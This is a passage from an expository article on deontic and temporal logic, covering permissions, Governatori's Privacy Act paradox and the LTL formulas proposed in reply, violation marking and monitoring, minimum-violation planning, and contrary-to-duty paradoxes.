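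Permissions can also be ranked. Governatori and colleagues imagine an Italian public employer with only one post left who may depart from equal treatment to favour either a disabled man or a non-disabled woman, and who ranks the disabled man first. If another law bars him from public employment because of a criminal conviction, the permission to favour the woman takes effect. Merely declining to use the first permission does not bring the second into effect, because not using a permission violates nothing. With ranked duties, the next duty comes into force when somebody breaks the one before it.

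### Does a permission need a prohibition?

The rewriting method can handle only permissions that are exceptions to some prohibition, and it is disputed whether there are any others. Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy that analysed the commands in the Vedas for some two thousand years, held that there are not. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi turned its principles into a formal logic in a paper in the conference proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). Mīmāṃsā thinkers assumed that every command must convey something new. Permitting an act that nobody has forbidden would not, so they inferred a general prohibition, or a general duty to abstain, from every permission. In the logic, "φ is permitted given ψ" implies that φ is forbidden in general or that ¬φ is obligatory in general. For the same reason, an act cannot be both obligatory and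 permitted in the same circumstances, so the logic rejects the law that obligation implies permission, which had made F look like a good translation. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi call most everyday acts "extra-normative" because they are neither commanded nor forbidden nor permitted.

They also retell a story that the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón made well known. The new chief of a hunting tribe issues a norm that permits hunting on certain days and forbids it on none. The tribe is dissatisfied because the norm changes nothing. Alchourrón agreed that a purely permissive norm matters little in practice in such a case, but he thought permissions become important when norms come from more than one source. If a village council below the chief could later ban hunting, the chief's permission would have some use.

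*Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions* (Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi, 2025) surveys other permissions that are not exceptions. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that permissions are useful even without a prior prohibition, because they help define rights. Audun Stolpe's logic of norms contains "antithetic" permissions, which cannot be withdrawn from a code without contradiction, such as permission for acts that a constitutional freedom of expression protects. A compliance specification cannot express either kind. If a constitution guarantees free speech and no statute restricts it, the guarantee does not change which runs are lawful, so it adds nothing to the formula.

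For the Mīmāṃsā school, a permitted act must also be one that the agent had better not do. A starving person may eat meat, but someone who abstains despite a specific permission earns merit. Ciabattoni and colleagues add this condition to the logic in the 2025 paper by comparing situations that differ only in whether the agent does the permitted act, and ranking the one without it higher. An LTL specification accepts both the run where the robot crosses at an officer's wave and the run where it waits for green, without ranking them. Many permissions in modern codes imply no such preference, so this is a gap in LTL only for codes that rank their permitted options.

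It is also hard to say what follows from a permission. A customer told that she may have coffee or tea will conclude that she may have either, though perhaps not both. If F expresses permission, this inference fails, because F(coffee ∨ tea) is true and F coffee is false on a run where she only ever drinks tea. Standard deontic logic does not support the inference either, and if we add it as an axiom, any permission entails permission to do anything at all. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2023) avoid that result by adding a restricted version, under which each option that follows must be feasible. They admit one debatable consequence, which is that a permitted act is also permitted in combination with any compatible act. For example, a robot that may use the lift may also use it while playing loud music.

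The last dispute concerns acts that a code does not mention. If "permitted" means no more than "not forbidden", every act is either permitted or forbidden, and no code has gaps. Navarro reports that the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin insisted on a sharp distinction between strong and weak permission to make sense of legal gaps, and held that judges have discretion when they meet one. Juan Ruiz Manero would replace this distinction with one between protected and unprotected permissions. LTL leaves no gaps, since every run either satisfies the specification or does not. A robot that sounds its chime at a customer's door at midnight, under a code that has never mentioned chimes, gets the same result as a robot that uses the lift with the express permission of the house rules, whereas Bulygin would leave the chime to a judge.

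## What does the Privacy Act example show?

Governatori's fictional Privacy Act is only three sections long, but it contains an exception, a way of making good a breach, and a rule that depends on a permission:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. If someone has collected personal information illegally, destroying it before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

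The Act defines personal and medical information so that no item is both. Governatori based the Act on the Australian Privacy Principles, from a 2012 amendment to Australia's privacy law, and reports that the Principles contain sections with the same logical structure.

Suppose a company without a court order collects a customer's personal information and, at the same moment, her medical information. It then realises that it had no right to the personal information and destroys it unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information, but the medical collection is still an offence because the company was never permitted to collect the personal information. The defence presupposes this, since a collection that the Act permitted would be legal and need no defence.

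Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors. All agreed without hesitation that the medical collection is illegal. He calls this check "pseudo empirical", since only a court or another body with authority to interpret such an Act could settle the question. Alechina and colleagues also accept the verdict, so it is not in dispute.

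Governatori abbreviates the relevant facts with four letters. A means that the company collects personal information, B that it destroys illegally collected personal information before accessing it, C that a court order authorises the collection of personal information, and D that the company collects medical information. The Act then has this logical form:

- L1: A is forbidden, and if A is forbidden and A happens, then B is obligatory.
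- L2: If C holds, A is permitted.
- L3: D is forbidden.
- L4: If A is permitted, D is permitted.

L2 is an exception to L1, and L4 is an exception to L3. Governatori calls the duty to do B a compensatory obligation, because a company that has done A illegally and then B is still within the law, though in a less ideal position than one that never did A. He works out these verdicts:

| Situation | Verdict |
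|---|---|
| C | compliant |
| no C, no A, no D | compliant |
| no C, A, B | weakly compliant: a breach that the company has made good |
| no C, A, no B | not compliant |
| no C, D | not compliant |

If a situation matches several rows, all their verdicts apply. The company in the test case matches the third and last rows, so it has repaired one breach and is guilty of another.

### Four formulas and a wrong verdict

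To put the Act into LTL, Governatori uses G for prohibitions and F for permissions. He also needs a formula for section 2. His first attempt had the condition G¬A ∧ A, which is never true, so he defines a new operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true of a run if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- φ is true at every position; or
- there are positions j and k, with j ≤ k, such that φ is false at j and ψ is true at k.

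So ¬A ⊗ B means that the company never collects personal information, or that it does so at some point and does B then or later. Alechina and colleagues point out that ⊗ adds nothing to the expressive power of LTL, because φ ⊗ ψ is equivalent to Gφ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ Fψ). Governatori's four formulas for the Act are:

- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → FA
- N3: G¬A → G¬D
- N4: FA → FD

He then describes a system with a single run, which matches the test case. No state has a court order. A and D are true at t1, B is true at t2, and the company neither collects nor destroys anything afterwards. On his account, a system complies if the formulas are true at all its states. The table shows whether they are.

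| | t1 (A, D) | t2 (B) | t3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | true: A now, B at t2 | true: no A from here on | true: no A from here on |
| N2 | true: no C | true: no C | true: no C |
| N3 | true: G¬A is false | true: G¬A and G¬D are both true | true: G¬A and G¬D are both true |
| N4 | true: FA and FD are both true | true: FA is false | true: FA is false |

All four formulas are true everywhere, so the system passes, although the company collected medical information illegally at t1. Governatori calls this a paradox.

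The wrong verdict comes from N3, which was supposed to mean "if A is forbidden, so is D". The company does A at t1, so the "if" part, G¬A, is false there. As Alechina and colleagues explain, N3 is then true at t1 whether or not the company does D. N3 is equivalent to FD → FA, and requiring this at every state amounts to requiring G(D → FA), so whenever the company collects medical information, it must also collect personal information at that moment or later. N3 doesn't detect the medical offence because the company committed the other offence at the same time. If it had collected the medical information one state later, at t2, N3 would have been false there and the system would have failed.

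The formulas also go wrong in the other direction. Each of them is false of some run that the Act allows:

| Lawful run | Formula that fails |
|---|---|
| The company has no court order at t1. It gets one at t2 and collects personal information then. | N1, at t1 |
| The company has a court order throughout and collects nothing. | N2 |
| The company has a court order throughout and collects only medical information. | N3 |
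| The company has a court order throughout and collects only personal information. | N4 |

N2 fails because, as with F lift, an unused permission counts as a breach. N1 fails because its condition is outside the scope of ⊗, just as the condition in ¬C → G¬A is outside the scope of G.

Governatori notes that N3 and N4 together make FA and FD equivalent, and he calls this side effect harmless for his purposes. But if the company in the test case had collected only the personal information at t1 and destroyed it at t2, it would be weakly compliant under the Act, yet N4 would be false at t1 because FA is true there and FD is not. If the company had also illegally collected medical information at t1, all four formulas would be true, so it would satisfy them only because it had committed a further offence.

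Alechina and colleagues blame N2, N3 and N4 for the paradox, rather than LTL, and the errors in both directions support them.

Governatori says that the paradox is easy to replicate in standard deontic logic as well as in LTL. He traces it to a definition that many deontic logics share, which counts an act as permitted if it occurs in at least one legal state. A state in which the company has collected personal information illegally and made good the breach is still legal, in a way. The definition therefore makes the illegal collection permitted, and section 3 then permits the medical collection as well. Governatori conjectures that every logic with this definition of permission has its own version of the paradox, but he adds that the existing logics would have to be analysed to check this.

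### The same Act in compliance software

Companies use compliance software to check whether their procedures respect the law, and several of these tools use temporal logic. *No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) applied the argument to this field, using an example inspired by real norms for which LTL gives a result that conflicts with the legal understanding of them. *Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks* (Hashmi, 2015), a doctoral thesis that Governatori supervised, used the Privacy Act to test a framework called COMPAS. Users of COMPAS choose ready-made patterns, such as "isAbsent" for something that must not occur, and the framework translates them into LTL.

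The patterns include none for permission. Hashmi explains why this might seem reasonable: nobody can violate a permission, so a compliance checker might appear not to need any. But without permissions the software would condemn a company that checks for a court order, finds one, and then collects both kinds of information. Hashmi therefore uses F again, as the dual of "isAbsent", and gets two formulas:

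- G(C ∨ G¬A ∨ F(A ∧ FB))
- G(FA ∨ G¬D)

These formulas no longer require a company to use its permissions, so a company that has a court order but collects nothing now passes. Hashmi tests the formulas on a process with three tasks: collect personal information, collect medical information, and destroy the personal information. There is no court order and the medical collection is illegal, but the process still passes.

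The formula G(FA ∨ G¬D) requires N3 to hold at every state, since FA ∨ G¬D is equivalent to G¬A → G¬D. It still classes a company that collects only medical information under a court order as non-compliant. It also wrongly accepts the three-task process, but that mistake depends on how Hashmi models facts. In Hashmi's model, a fact stays true once a task has brought it about, so A means "the company has collected personal information" and is true from the first task onwards. FA is then true at every state. If A were true only at the moment of collection, then at the second task D would be true and no A would follow, so the formula would be false and the process would rightly fail. Governatori's run is a problem under either reading of A because its two collections are simultaneous.

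### Three formulas in reply

Alechina and colleagues do not try to translate the sections of the Act one at a time. They write one formula for each kind of run:

- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB)))

On a fully compliant run, the company collects information only when it has a court order. On a weakly compliant run, it collects personal information without an order at least once and does B after every such collection, but it never collects medical information without an order. On a violating run, it at some point either collects medical information without an order, or collects personal information without an order and never does B from then on.

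Alechina and colleagues state that these formulas partition the set of all runs, meaning that every run satisfies exactly one of them. To prove this, it is enough to ask three yes-or-no questions about a run:

- Does the company ever collect personal information without an order? Call the answer p. It is yes when F(¬C ∧ A) is true.
- Does it ever collect medical information without an order? Call the answer m. It is yes when F(¬C ∧ D) is true.
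- Does it ever collect personal information without an order and never do B from then on? Call the answer u. It is yes when F(¬C ∧ A ∧ ¬FB) is true.

If u is yes, so is p. The formula for full compliance excludes every state with a collection and no order, so it is true exactly when p and m are both no. The formula for weak compliance is true exactly when p is yes and m and u are both no. The formula for violation is true exactly when m or u is yes, because "at some point, X or Y" means the same as "at some point X, or at some point Y".

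Every run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. If m or u is yes, the run is violating. It is not weakly compliant, since that requires m and u to both be no. It is not fully compliant either, since that requires m and p to both be no, and p is yes whenever u is yes. If m and u are both no, the run is not violating. It is weakly compliant if p is yes and fully compliant if p is no.

The reply classifies Governatori's run as violating because the company collects medical information at t1 without an order. It also classifies Hashmi's three-task process as violating. The four lawful runs that N1 to N4 rejected are all fully compliant. The company that collected and destroyed only personal information is weakly compliant, as Governatori said it should be. The reply gets every case right using only standard LTL.

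The formulas are correct if A is true only at the moment of collection. If A stays true afterwards, as in Hashmi's model, and a company collects information under an order that later expires, A will be true and C false. The formulas would then require the company to destroy information that it collected lawfully.

B is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose the company illegally collects Smith's file at t1 and Jones's file at t2, and B is true at t3. The condition (¬C ∧ A) → FB then holds at both t1 and t2, so one destruction covers both collections. This is right if B means that the company destroys everything it has collected illegally. But if B is true whenever the company destroys any such file, the company can shred Jones's file, keep Smith's, and still count as weakly compliant. An engineer can use a separate letter for each file, but only if the list of files is fixed. If the number of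 files is unlimited, no LTL formula can require a separate destruction for each collection, because that would require counting collections without limit.

Alechina and colleagues mention two other weaknesses in their formulas, which they keep so that readers can compare them with Governatori's. They would rather replace B with ¬Read U Destroyed, which means that nobody reads the data before the company destroys it. B treats this as a single fact, although it depends on what happened between the collection and the destruction. They also observe that a real law would set a time limit, such as the next state. With XB in place of FB, an auditor would know one state after an illegal collection whether the company had compensated for it.

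### Written after the fact?

Governatori gave two reasons for calling such formulas useless. He held that people must do the legal reasoning first, and that a system always passes a test derived from that system. Alechina and colleagues do not answer him in their 2016 note, so both objections still need an answer.

As with the tram-lane formula, the test here is not circular. Alechina and colleagues wrote their formulas from the text of the Act, and Hashmi's three-task process does not satisfy them. The test would be circular only if someone listed the lawful runs of one company's process, turned the list into a formula, and checked the same runs against it. Even that formula would be informative once the company changed its process.

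The charge that people have already done the legal reasoning is correct. Before Alechina and colleagues could write ¬C → ¬D, somebody had to work out that a court order is the only thing that permits a company to collect personal information, and that destroying the information afterwards excuses the collection without permitting it. These are the questions that Governatori put to the lawyers. The formulas record the answers and would record wrong answers just as readily. Suppose an engineer believes that a destruction excuses the medical collection too. She would write

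- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ (A ∨ D)) ∧ G((¬C ∧ (A ∨ D)) → FB)
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (A ∨ D) ∧ ¬FB)

and keep the formula for full compliance. Her three formulas also partition the set of all runs, by much the same proof, but they clear the company in the test case. The partition guarantees that every run gets exactly one verdict, and the verdict can still be legally wrong.

LTL can take over some of this reasoning if the engineer adds an atomic fact. Let "allowed" mean that the company is permitted to collect personal information. The Act then becomes

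G(allowed ↔ C) ∧ G((A ∧ ¬allowed) → FB) ∧ G(D → allowed).

This formula is true of exactly the runs that are fully or weakly compliant, provided that the label "allowed" appears at the states where C is true. It also follows the text of the Act more closely, because G(D → allowed) expresses section 3 without mentioning court orders. If parliament later also permits collecting personal information with the customer's consent, the engineer must replace the first conjunct with G(allowed ↔ (C ∨ consent)) rather than add another, as with the officer's clause in the traffic code. The other two conjuncts stay the same.

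Somebody must still read the Act and write the definition of "allowed", but only once. Hashmi considers an expert who records by hand which obligations are in force at each state of a business process. For a real process of medium size, with about 40 tasks, the expert would have to fill in over 25,000 states, with more than 100 obligations to consider. Hashmi concludes that software must derive the obligations from the rules. This is a strong argument against labelling states by hand, but it doesn't apply to a definition such as G(allowed ↔ C), which labels every state at once. Writing a hundred such definitions correctly is still difficult when many of the rules are exceptions to one another.

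Later work partly automates that step. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) start from a logic with its own operators for obligation and permission, so a user can state exceptions directly. Their example rules for a pandemic include a duty to stay in quarantine, a permission to leave in an emergency, and a fine for breaking the duty, the same elements as in the first two sections of the Privacy Act. For a restricted class of such rules, they prove that a translation into LTL exists whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the rules. The translation treats "quarantine is obligatory" as a new atomic fact and adds formulas that determine when it is true, much as the biconditional determines when "allowed" is true.

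## How can a run be marked as a violation and still continue?

The three formulas for the Privacy Act give each run a single verdict. A company that illegally collects one medical file gets the same verdict, "violating", as a company that illegally collects a thousand, and neither can change its verdict by obeying the Act from then on.

The simplest prohibition has the same problem. Let d mean that the delivery robot is in danger, for example on the crossing at red, and suppose that two robots each work for 1,000 steps. The first enters danger only at step 10, and the second enters it at step 10 and at 99 later steps. G¬d is false of both runs, and nothing either robot does in the last 990 steps can change that. Most people would still want both robots to stay out of danger after step 10, and would think the second robot's record much worse.

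Combining several rules makes the verdict coarser still. In *Evaluating Compliance*, Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018) define compliance with a set of rules as satisfying every rule in the set. On this definition, a robot that breaks one rule out of fifty gets the same verdict as one that breaks all fifty.

### Stopping before the breach

An agent can avoid a violation by ending the run before one occurs. In *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (2013), van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues designed an agent that can adopt new norms while it is running. In their example, a rescue robot must tell the other searchers that it has surveyed a room before it moves to another. They write such norms in LTL and convert them into rules about the present state and the next one. The agent rejects any action that would break a rule, even if its own program would choose it, and performs any action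 that a rule requires. If every available action would break a norm, it may abort.

*A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "weak norm compliance" when a run is judged only up to the point where a violation was about to occur. (In the Privacy Act, weak compliance instead means that the company has made good every breach.) Suppose the robot is halfway across the road and the light is about to turn red. If the robot aborts now, its run ends while the light is green, so G(red → ¬crossing) is true of that finite run. But the robot is still on the crossing when the light changes.

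The 2015 paper therefore also studies a stronger notion, which applies to infinite runs. Not every agent can meet it for every set of norms, and no agent can if the norms are inconsistent. The agent also decides from its current state alone, which saves computation but can lead to a conflict that planning ahead would have avoided. Neither paper covers what should happen after a breach. The 2013 paper does not address which norm to break when no action complies, and the 2015 paper leaves duties that arise from a breach to a separate exception-handling process. Aborting the run leaves LTL unchanged and keeps the formula true by shortening the run.

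### A mark for wrongdoing

An engineer can record a breach instead of preventing it. She adds an atomic fact v, for "violation", and weakens Gp to G(p ∨ v). For the robot this gives G(¬d ∨ v), which requires that at every state the robot is out of danger or the state is marked as a violation. The run with 100 entries satisfies this formula if v is true at each of the 100 states where the robot is in danger.

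The formula G(¬d ∨ v) no longer rules out any behaviour, because we can make it true of any run by putting the mark v on every state. Some instruction outside the formula has to keep v rare, such as "prefer the run that needs the fewest marks". That instruction distinguishes the two robots, because each state with danger needs a mark, so one robot needs 1 and the other needs 100. The engineer could instead define the mark with G(v ↔ d), but v would then be an abbreviation for d, and the formula would still give no reason to avoid it. If there are several rules, each needs its own mark. Otherwise, a robot that stands on the crossing at red with its parcel box unlocked gets one mark for two breaches.

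The logician Alan Ross Anderson had a similar idea in 1958, when he proposed to reduce deontic logic to the logic of necessity and possibility. His reduction uses a constant, S, for an unspecified sanction. As Smiley explains in *Relative necessity*, Anderson counted an act as forbidden if doing it entails the sanction, and as obligatory if omitting it does. Lobovikov, in *A New (Non-Andersonian) Attitude*, gives the formula from a later work of Anderson's, with □ for "necessarily":

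Op ↔ □(¬p → S)

¬p → S is equivalent to p ∨ S, so replacing □ with G and S with v turns the right-hand side into G(p ∨ v).

This definition avoids the main fault of reading G as "ought". □(¬p → S) does not entail p, so if p is false, S follows without contradiction. The reduction must assume that the sanction is avoidable, because if S were true in every possible situation, □(¬p → S) would hold for every p, and everything would be obligatory.

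Replacing □ with G has a drawback, because □ covers all possible situations and G covers only one run. If the robot never happens to sound its chime, G(¬chime ∨ v) is true of its run even though nobody has forbidden chiming. Under Anderson's definition, chiming would be forbidden only if it led to the sanction in every possible situation. We can use G(p ∨ v) to check a run against a norm that somebody has already issued, but the formula can be true of a run when no such norm exists.

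The meaning of S also matters. If S means that somebody actually punishes the offender, a robot that crosses at red unnoticed makes both p and S false, which implies that crossing at red was never forbidden. S works better as "somebody has done wrong", though the definition then presupposes the idea of wrongdoing instead of explaining it. According to Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, systems of this kind define "A is obligatory" as e ⇒ A, where e is a constant for "the good thing" and ⇒ is an implication. Failing to do A then implies that the good thing is absent, so the absence of e plays the role of S. In both versions, the logic determines where the mark belongs, but the reason to avoid it comes from the meaning people give the constant.

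### Describing the breach

An engineer can also write a formula for the breach itself instead of using a mark. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan do this in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), citing Anderson's reduction as their model. They negate each norm's compliance specification to get a violation specification. For a punctual obligation to do α when β holds, negation turns G(β → α) into F(β ∧ ¬α).

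Maintenance and achievement obligations also have a deadline, δ. Neufeld and colleagues express them with the operator R ("release"), defined as φ R ψ = ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ). The formula φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the first state where φ holds, or forever if φ never does. Its negation is therefore ¬φ U ¬ψ, a formula with U.

| Obligation when β holds | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
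|---|---|---|
| Punctual: α now | G(β → α) | F(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance: keep α until δ | G(β → (δ R α)) | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement: α at least once before δ | G(β → (α R ¬δ)) | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

These formulas are strict about the moment of the deadline. Suppose the robot must deliver by six o'clock, and it reaches the door in the very state where the clock strikes six:

- s0: the robot sets off (β)
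- s1: the robot is on the road
- s2: the robot is at the door (α), and it is six o'clock (δ)

At s0, ¬α U δ is true because δ holds at s2 and α fails at s0 and s1, so the delivery counts as a breach. That is correct if the rule is "before six", which is how Neufeld and colleagues define achievement obligations, but wrong if the rule is "by six". For "by six", the engineer needs F(β ∧ (¬α U (δ ∧ ¬α))), which is true only if the deadline arrives and the robot has still not delivered. In the printed version, a duty that arises in the same state as its deadline is broken immediately, even if the robot is already at the door.

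The maintenance formula has the same feature. A robot that must keep the parcel box locked until it reaches the door breaches the duty if it unlocks the box in the state where it arrives. To allow unlocking in that state, the engineer can use F(β ∧ (¬δ U (¬α ∧ ¬δ))).

A violation specification is the negation of the compliance specification, so it sorts runs into the same two groups and repeats any mistake. Fd is true of both the run with one entry and the run with 100, and Neufeld and colleagues point out that such a formula, once true, stays true indefinitely. They work around this outside the logic by giving each formula its own penalty and resetting it after each breach. Keeping the formulas separate also lets an auditor see which of fifty norms a robot broke.

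An auditor could also remove the F and evaluate the rest of the formula at every position of the run. With F(β ∧ ¬α), this lets her count every breaching state. With the maintenance formula, the count can be misleading. Suppose β means "the parcel is on board", which is true at s0, s1 and s2, and the box is open only at s2. Then β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α) is true at all three states, although the robot opened the box only once. Now suppose β is true only at s0, when somebody loads the parcel, and the robot opens the box ten times on the way. Then the formula is true only at s0. The auditor therefore has to decide what counts as one violation before she starts counting.

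### Verdicts on unfinished runs

A monitor watches a run while it is still going on. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, in *Monitoring Business Metaconstraints Based on LTL & LDL for Finite Traces* (2014), built one for business processes, which eventually end. It gives one of four verdicts on a formula at each step:

- permanently true: the run so far satisfies the formula, and so will every continuation;
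- temporarily true: the run so far satisfies it, but some continuation will not;
- temporarily false: the run so far does not satisfy it, but some continuation will;
- permanently false: the run so far does not satisfy it, and no continuation will.

For example, suppose the robot is on the crossing at red at s2 and then delivers the parcel. A monitor for three formulas gives these verdicts:

| | G(red → ¬crossing) | F door | G(parcel → F door) |
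|---|---|---|---|
| s0, s1: parcel on board | temporarily true | temporarily false | temporarily false |
| s2: on the crossing at red | permanently false | temporarily false | temporarily false |
| s3: at the door | permanently false | permanently true | temporarily true |
| s4: back in the depot | permanently false | permanently true | temporarily true |

The verdict on G(parcel → F door) never becomes permanent while the run is going on, because somebody may load another parcel.

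To compute the verdicts, the software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run one step at a time. A run satisfies the formula if it ends in one of the automaton's accepting states. When the automaton is in an accepting state, the verdict is permanently true if it can reach only accepting states from there, and temporarily true if it can still reach a non-accepting one. The two "false" verdicts work the same way, with accepting and non-accepting states swapped.

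Monitoring the conjunction of several rules can reveal that a violation is unavoidable before any single rule is broken. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2022), a customer who pays for a registration must later get a ticket, and nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. A customer who pays and then cancels has not yet broken either rule, but she will break one whether or not she gets the ticket. The monitor for the conjunction reports "permanently false" as soon as she cancels, while the monitors for the individual rules still give temporary verdicts.

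Four verdicts distinguish a duty that is still open from one that can no longer be met, but they do not distinguish one breach from 100. G¬d becomes permanently false at step 10 for both robots, and De Giacomo and colleagues observe that monitoring can stop once a verdict is permanent. A further kind of rule, which they call a metaconstraint, keeps the run under supervision after a breach. Its condition is a verdict on another rule.

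De Giacomo and colleagues' 2014 example is a purchase order that the customer may not cancel after closing it, written G(close → ¬F cancel). The metaconstraint requires a supplementary payment if this formula is permanently false. In its simplest form, a payment made before the cancellation also counts. They then tried to require a payment afterwards, but their formula requires one after every initial part of the run that already contains the breach. The complete run is one such part, and nothing comes after it, so no run with a breach can satisfy the formula. The 2022 version fixes this by requiring the payment after at least one such part.

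They write these rules in LDLf, an extension of LTLf with regular expressions, in which they can construct a formula for each verdict. This example does not need the extension, since the following LTLf formula also requires a payment after the forbidden cancellation:

F(close ∧ F cancel) → F(close ∧ F(cancel ∧ XF pay)).

The gain therefore comes mainly from the monitor and from having a second rule that can still be satisfied after the first is broken. In the 2022 paper, a customer who both cancels and gets a ticket must return the ticket. De Giacomo and colleagues count a run in which she returns it as non-compliant with the original rules but compliant with the revised ones. Adding a conjunct never makes more runs compliant, so the revised rules must have dropped the original ban as a conjunct and kept it only in the condition of the new rule. The separate monitor for the ban still outputs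 "permanently false", so anyone checking whether a breach occurred has to consult it as well.

### Counting and weighing breaches

In robot route planning, often no run can satisfy the whole task, so researchers look for the run that violates it least. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) takes a set of LTL formulas, each with a reward, and finds a strategy that earns the highest total reward for the formulas it satisfies. It does this without trying every subset of the formulas, since fifty formulas have more than 10¹⁵ subsets. The planner can choose which formulas to give up, but each formula earns either its full reward or none. If the robot has to enter danger once, it loses the whole reward for G¬d, and 99 further entries don't lower the total any further.

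Other planners assign a penalty to each step. In *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), the planner relaxes the formula's automaton so that the robot may make a forbidden move, with a penalty that depends on how far the facts at that state are from those the move requires. The best run is the one with the lowest total penalty among those the relaxed automaton accepts. For G¬d, we can set the penalty at 1 for each state with danger. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) uses an average instead of a total. If the task is feasible, the planner looks for a policy that satisfies the formula with at least a chosen probability. If the probability of satisfying it is zero, the planner minimises the average violation.

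On an infinite run, totals and averages distinguish different things:

| Entries into danger | G¬d | Total cost | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | false | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | false | 100 | 0 |
| every tenth step, for ever | false | infinite | 0.1 |
| every second step, for ever | false | infinite | 0.5 |

The total penalty distinguishes one entry from 100 but cannot compare two robots that keep offending for ever. The average penalty can compare those two robots, but on an infinite run it ignores any finite number of offences. On a run of 1,000 steps, both measures distinguish one entry from 100. The formula is G¬d throughout and the penalties are attached to the automaton, so the ability to make these distinctions again comes from outside the logic.

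Many-valued readings change the logic itself by giving a formula a number in place of "true" or "false". The usual example is signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that vary over time, such as speed. Its number, called robustness, measures how far a run is from breaking the formula, and is negative if the run breaks it. For the formula "the speed is always at most 30 km/h", robustness is usually defined as the smallest value of 30 minus the speed at any moment. A car that peaks at 33 km/h scores −3, whether it reaches that speed once or a hundred times, and a car that peaks at 60 scores −30. The score therefore measures how serious the worst breach was, but not how often breaches occurred.

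*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies minimum-violation planning to automated driving. A car may be unable to obey every traffic rule because other drivers break theirs, the written rules are too restrictive, or the planner's assumptions are wrong. The planner then chooses the trajectory that violates the rules least, measuring each violation by the negative part of the rule's robustness score. A non-negative score must guarantee that the car obeyed the rule, so every breach is counted, but some trajectories that obey the rule may be counted as violations too.

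The planner also ranks the rules and compares trajectories by the most important rule first. Adding up rewards can give a different answer. Suppose G¬d has a reward of 5 and two rules about the customer's convenience have rewards of 3 each. If the robot cannot satisfy G¬d together with either of the other two, a planner that maximises the total reward sends the robot into danger, because the two convenience rules earn 6 and G¬d earns only 5. A planner that ranks G¬d first keeps the robot out of danger however many convenience rules it has to break.

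## Why is reparation hard to state in temporal logic?

A borrower who returns a library book late must pay a fine, and somebody who has hurt a friend ought to apologise. Philosophers call these rules contrary-to-duty obligations because they apply only after a person has broken another rule. Returning the book on time is the primary duty, and paying the fine is the secondary duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that we have such rules because most people neglect their duties from time to time, and it still matters what they do next.

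Machines need secondary duties too, partly because others can put them in breach. An article on the robotics site Robohub, *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, gives the example of a car that must keep ten metres from the vehicles in front of it and behind it. If the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. The car cannot stop another driver from closing the gap, so it needs a rule for that case.

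### Two puzzles

In 1963, Roderick Chisholm was one of the first philosophers to notice that deontic logic handles secondary duties badly. His example has four sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives their most natural translation into standard deontic logic. Let h mean that Jones goes to help his neighbours, and t that he tells them he is coming.

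| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. | Oh |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(h → t) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬h → O¬t |
| He does not go. | ¬h |

Oh and O(h → t) imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while ¬h → O¬t and ¬h imply that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that excludes such conflicts, so the formulas contradict one another, although the four sentences describe an ordinary situation. Dropping the axiom does not help much because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a single pair of conflicting duties then makes every act both obligatory and forbidden.

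James Forrester published a sharper puzzle in 1984, known as the gentle murder. Robinson (1986), in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”*, states its two rules: Smith ought not to murder Jones, and it ought to be that if Smith murders Jones, he murders him gently. Suppose Smith does murder Jones. Forrester held that Smith then ought to murder him gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and in standard deontic logic whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first rule. According to Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, Hector-Neri Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic, though Joaquin thinks it is only badly formulated.

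LTL avoids both contradictions. Let k mean that the agent kills somebody and g that it does so gently. The formulas G¬k and G(k → g) are consistent, since every run without a killing satisfies both. But G¬k entails G(k → g), because a conditional is true when its "if" part is false, so the duty to kill gently adds nothing to the specification.

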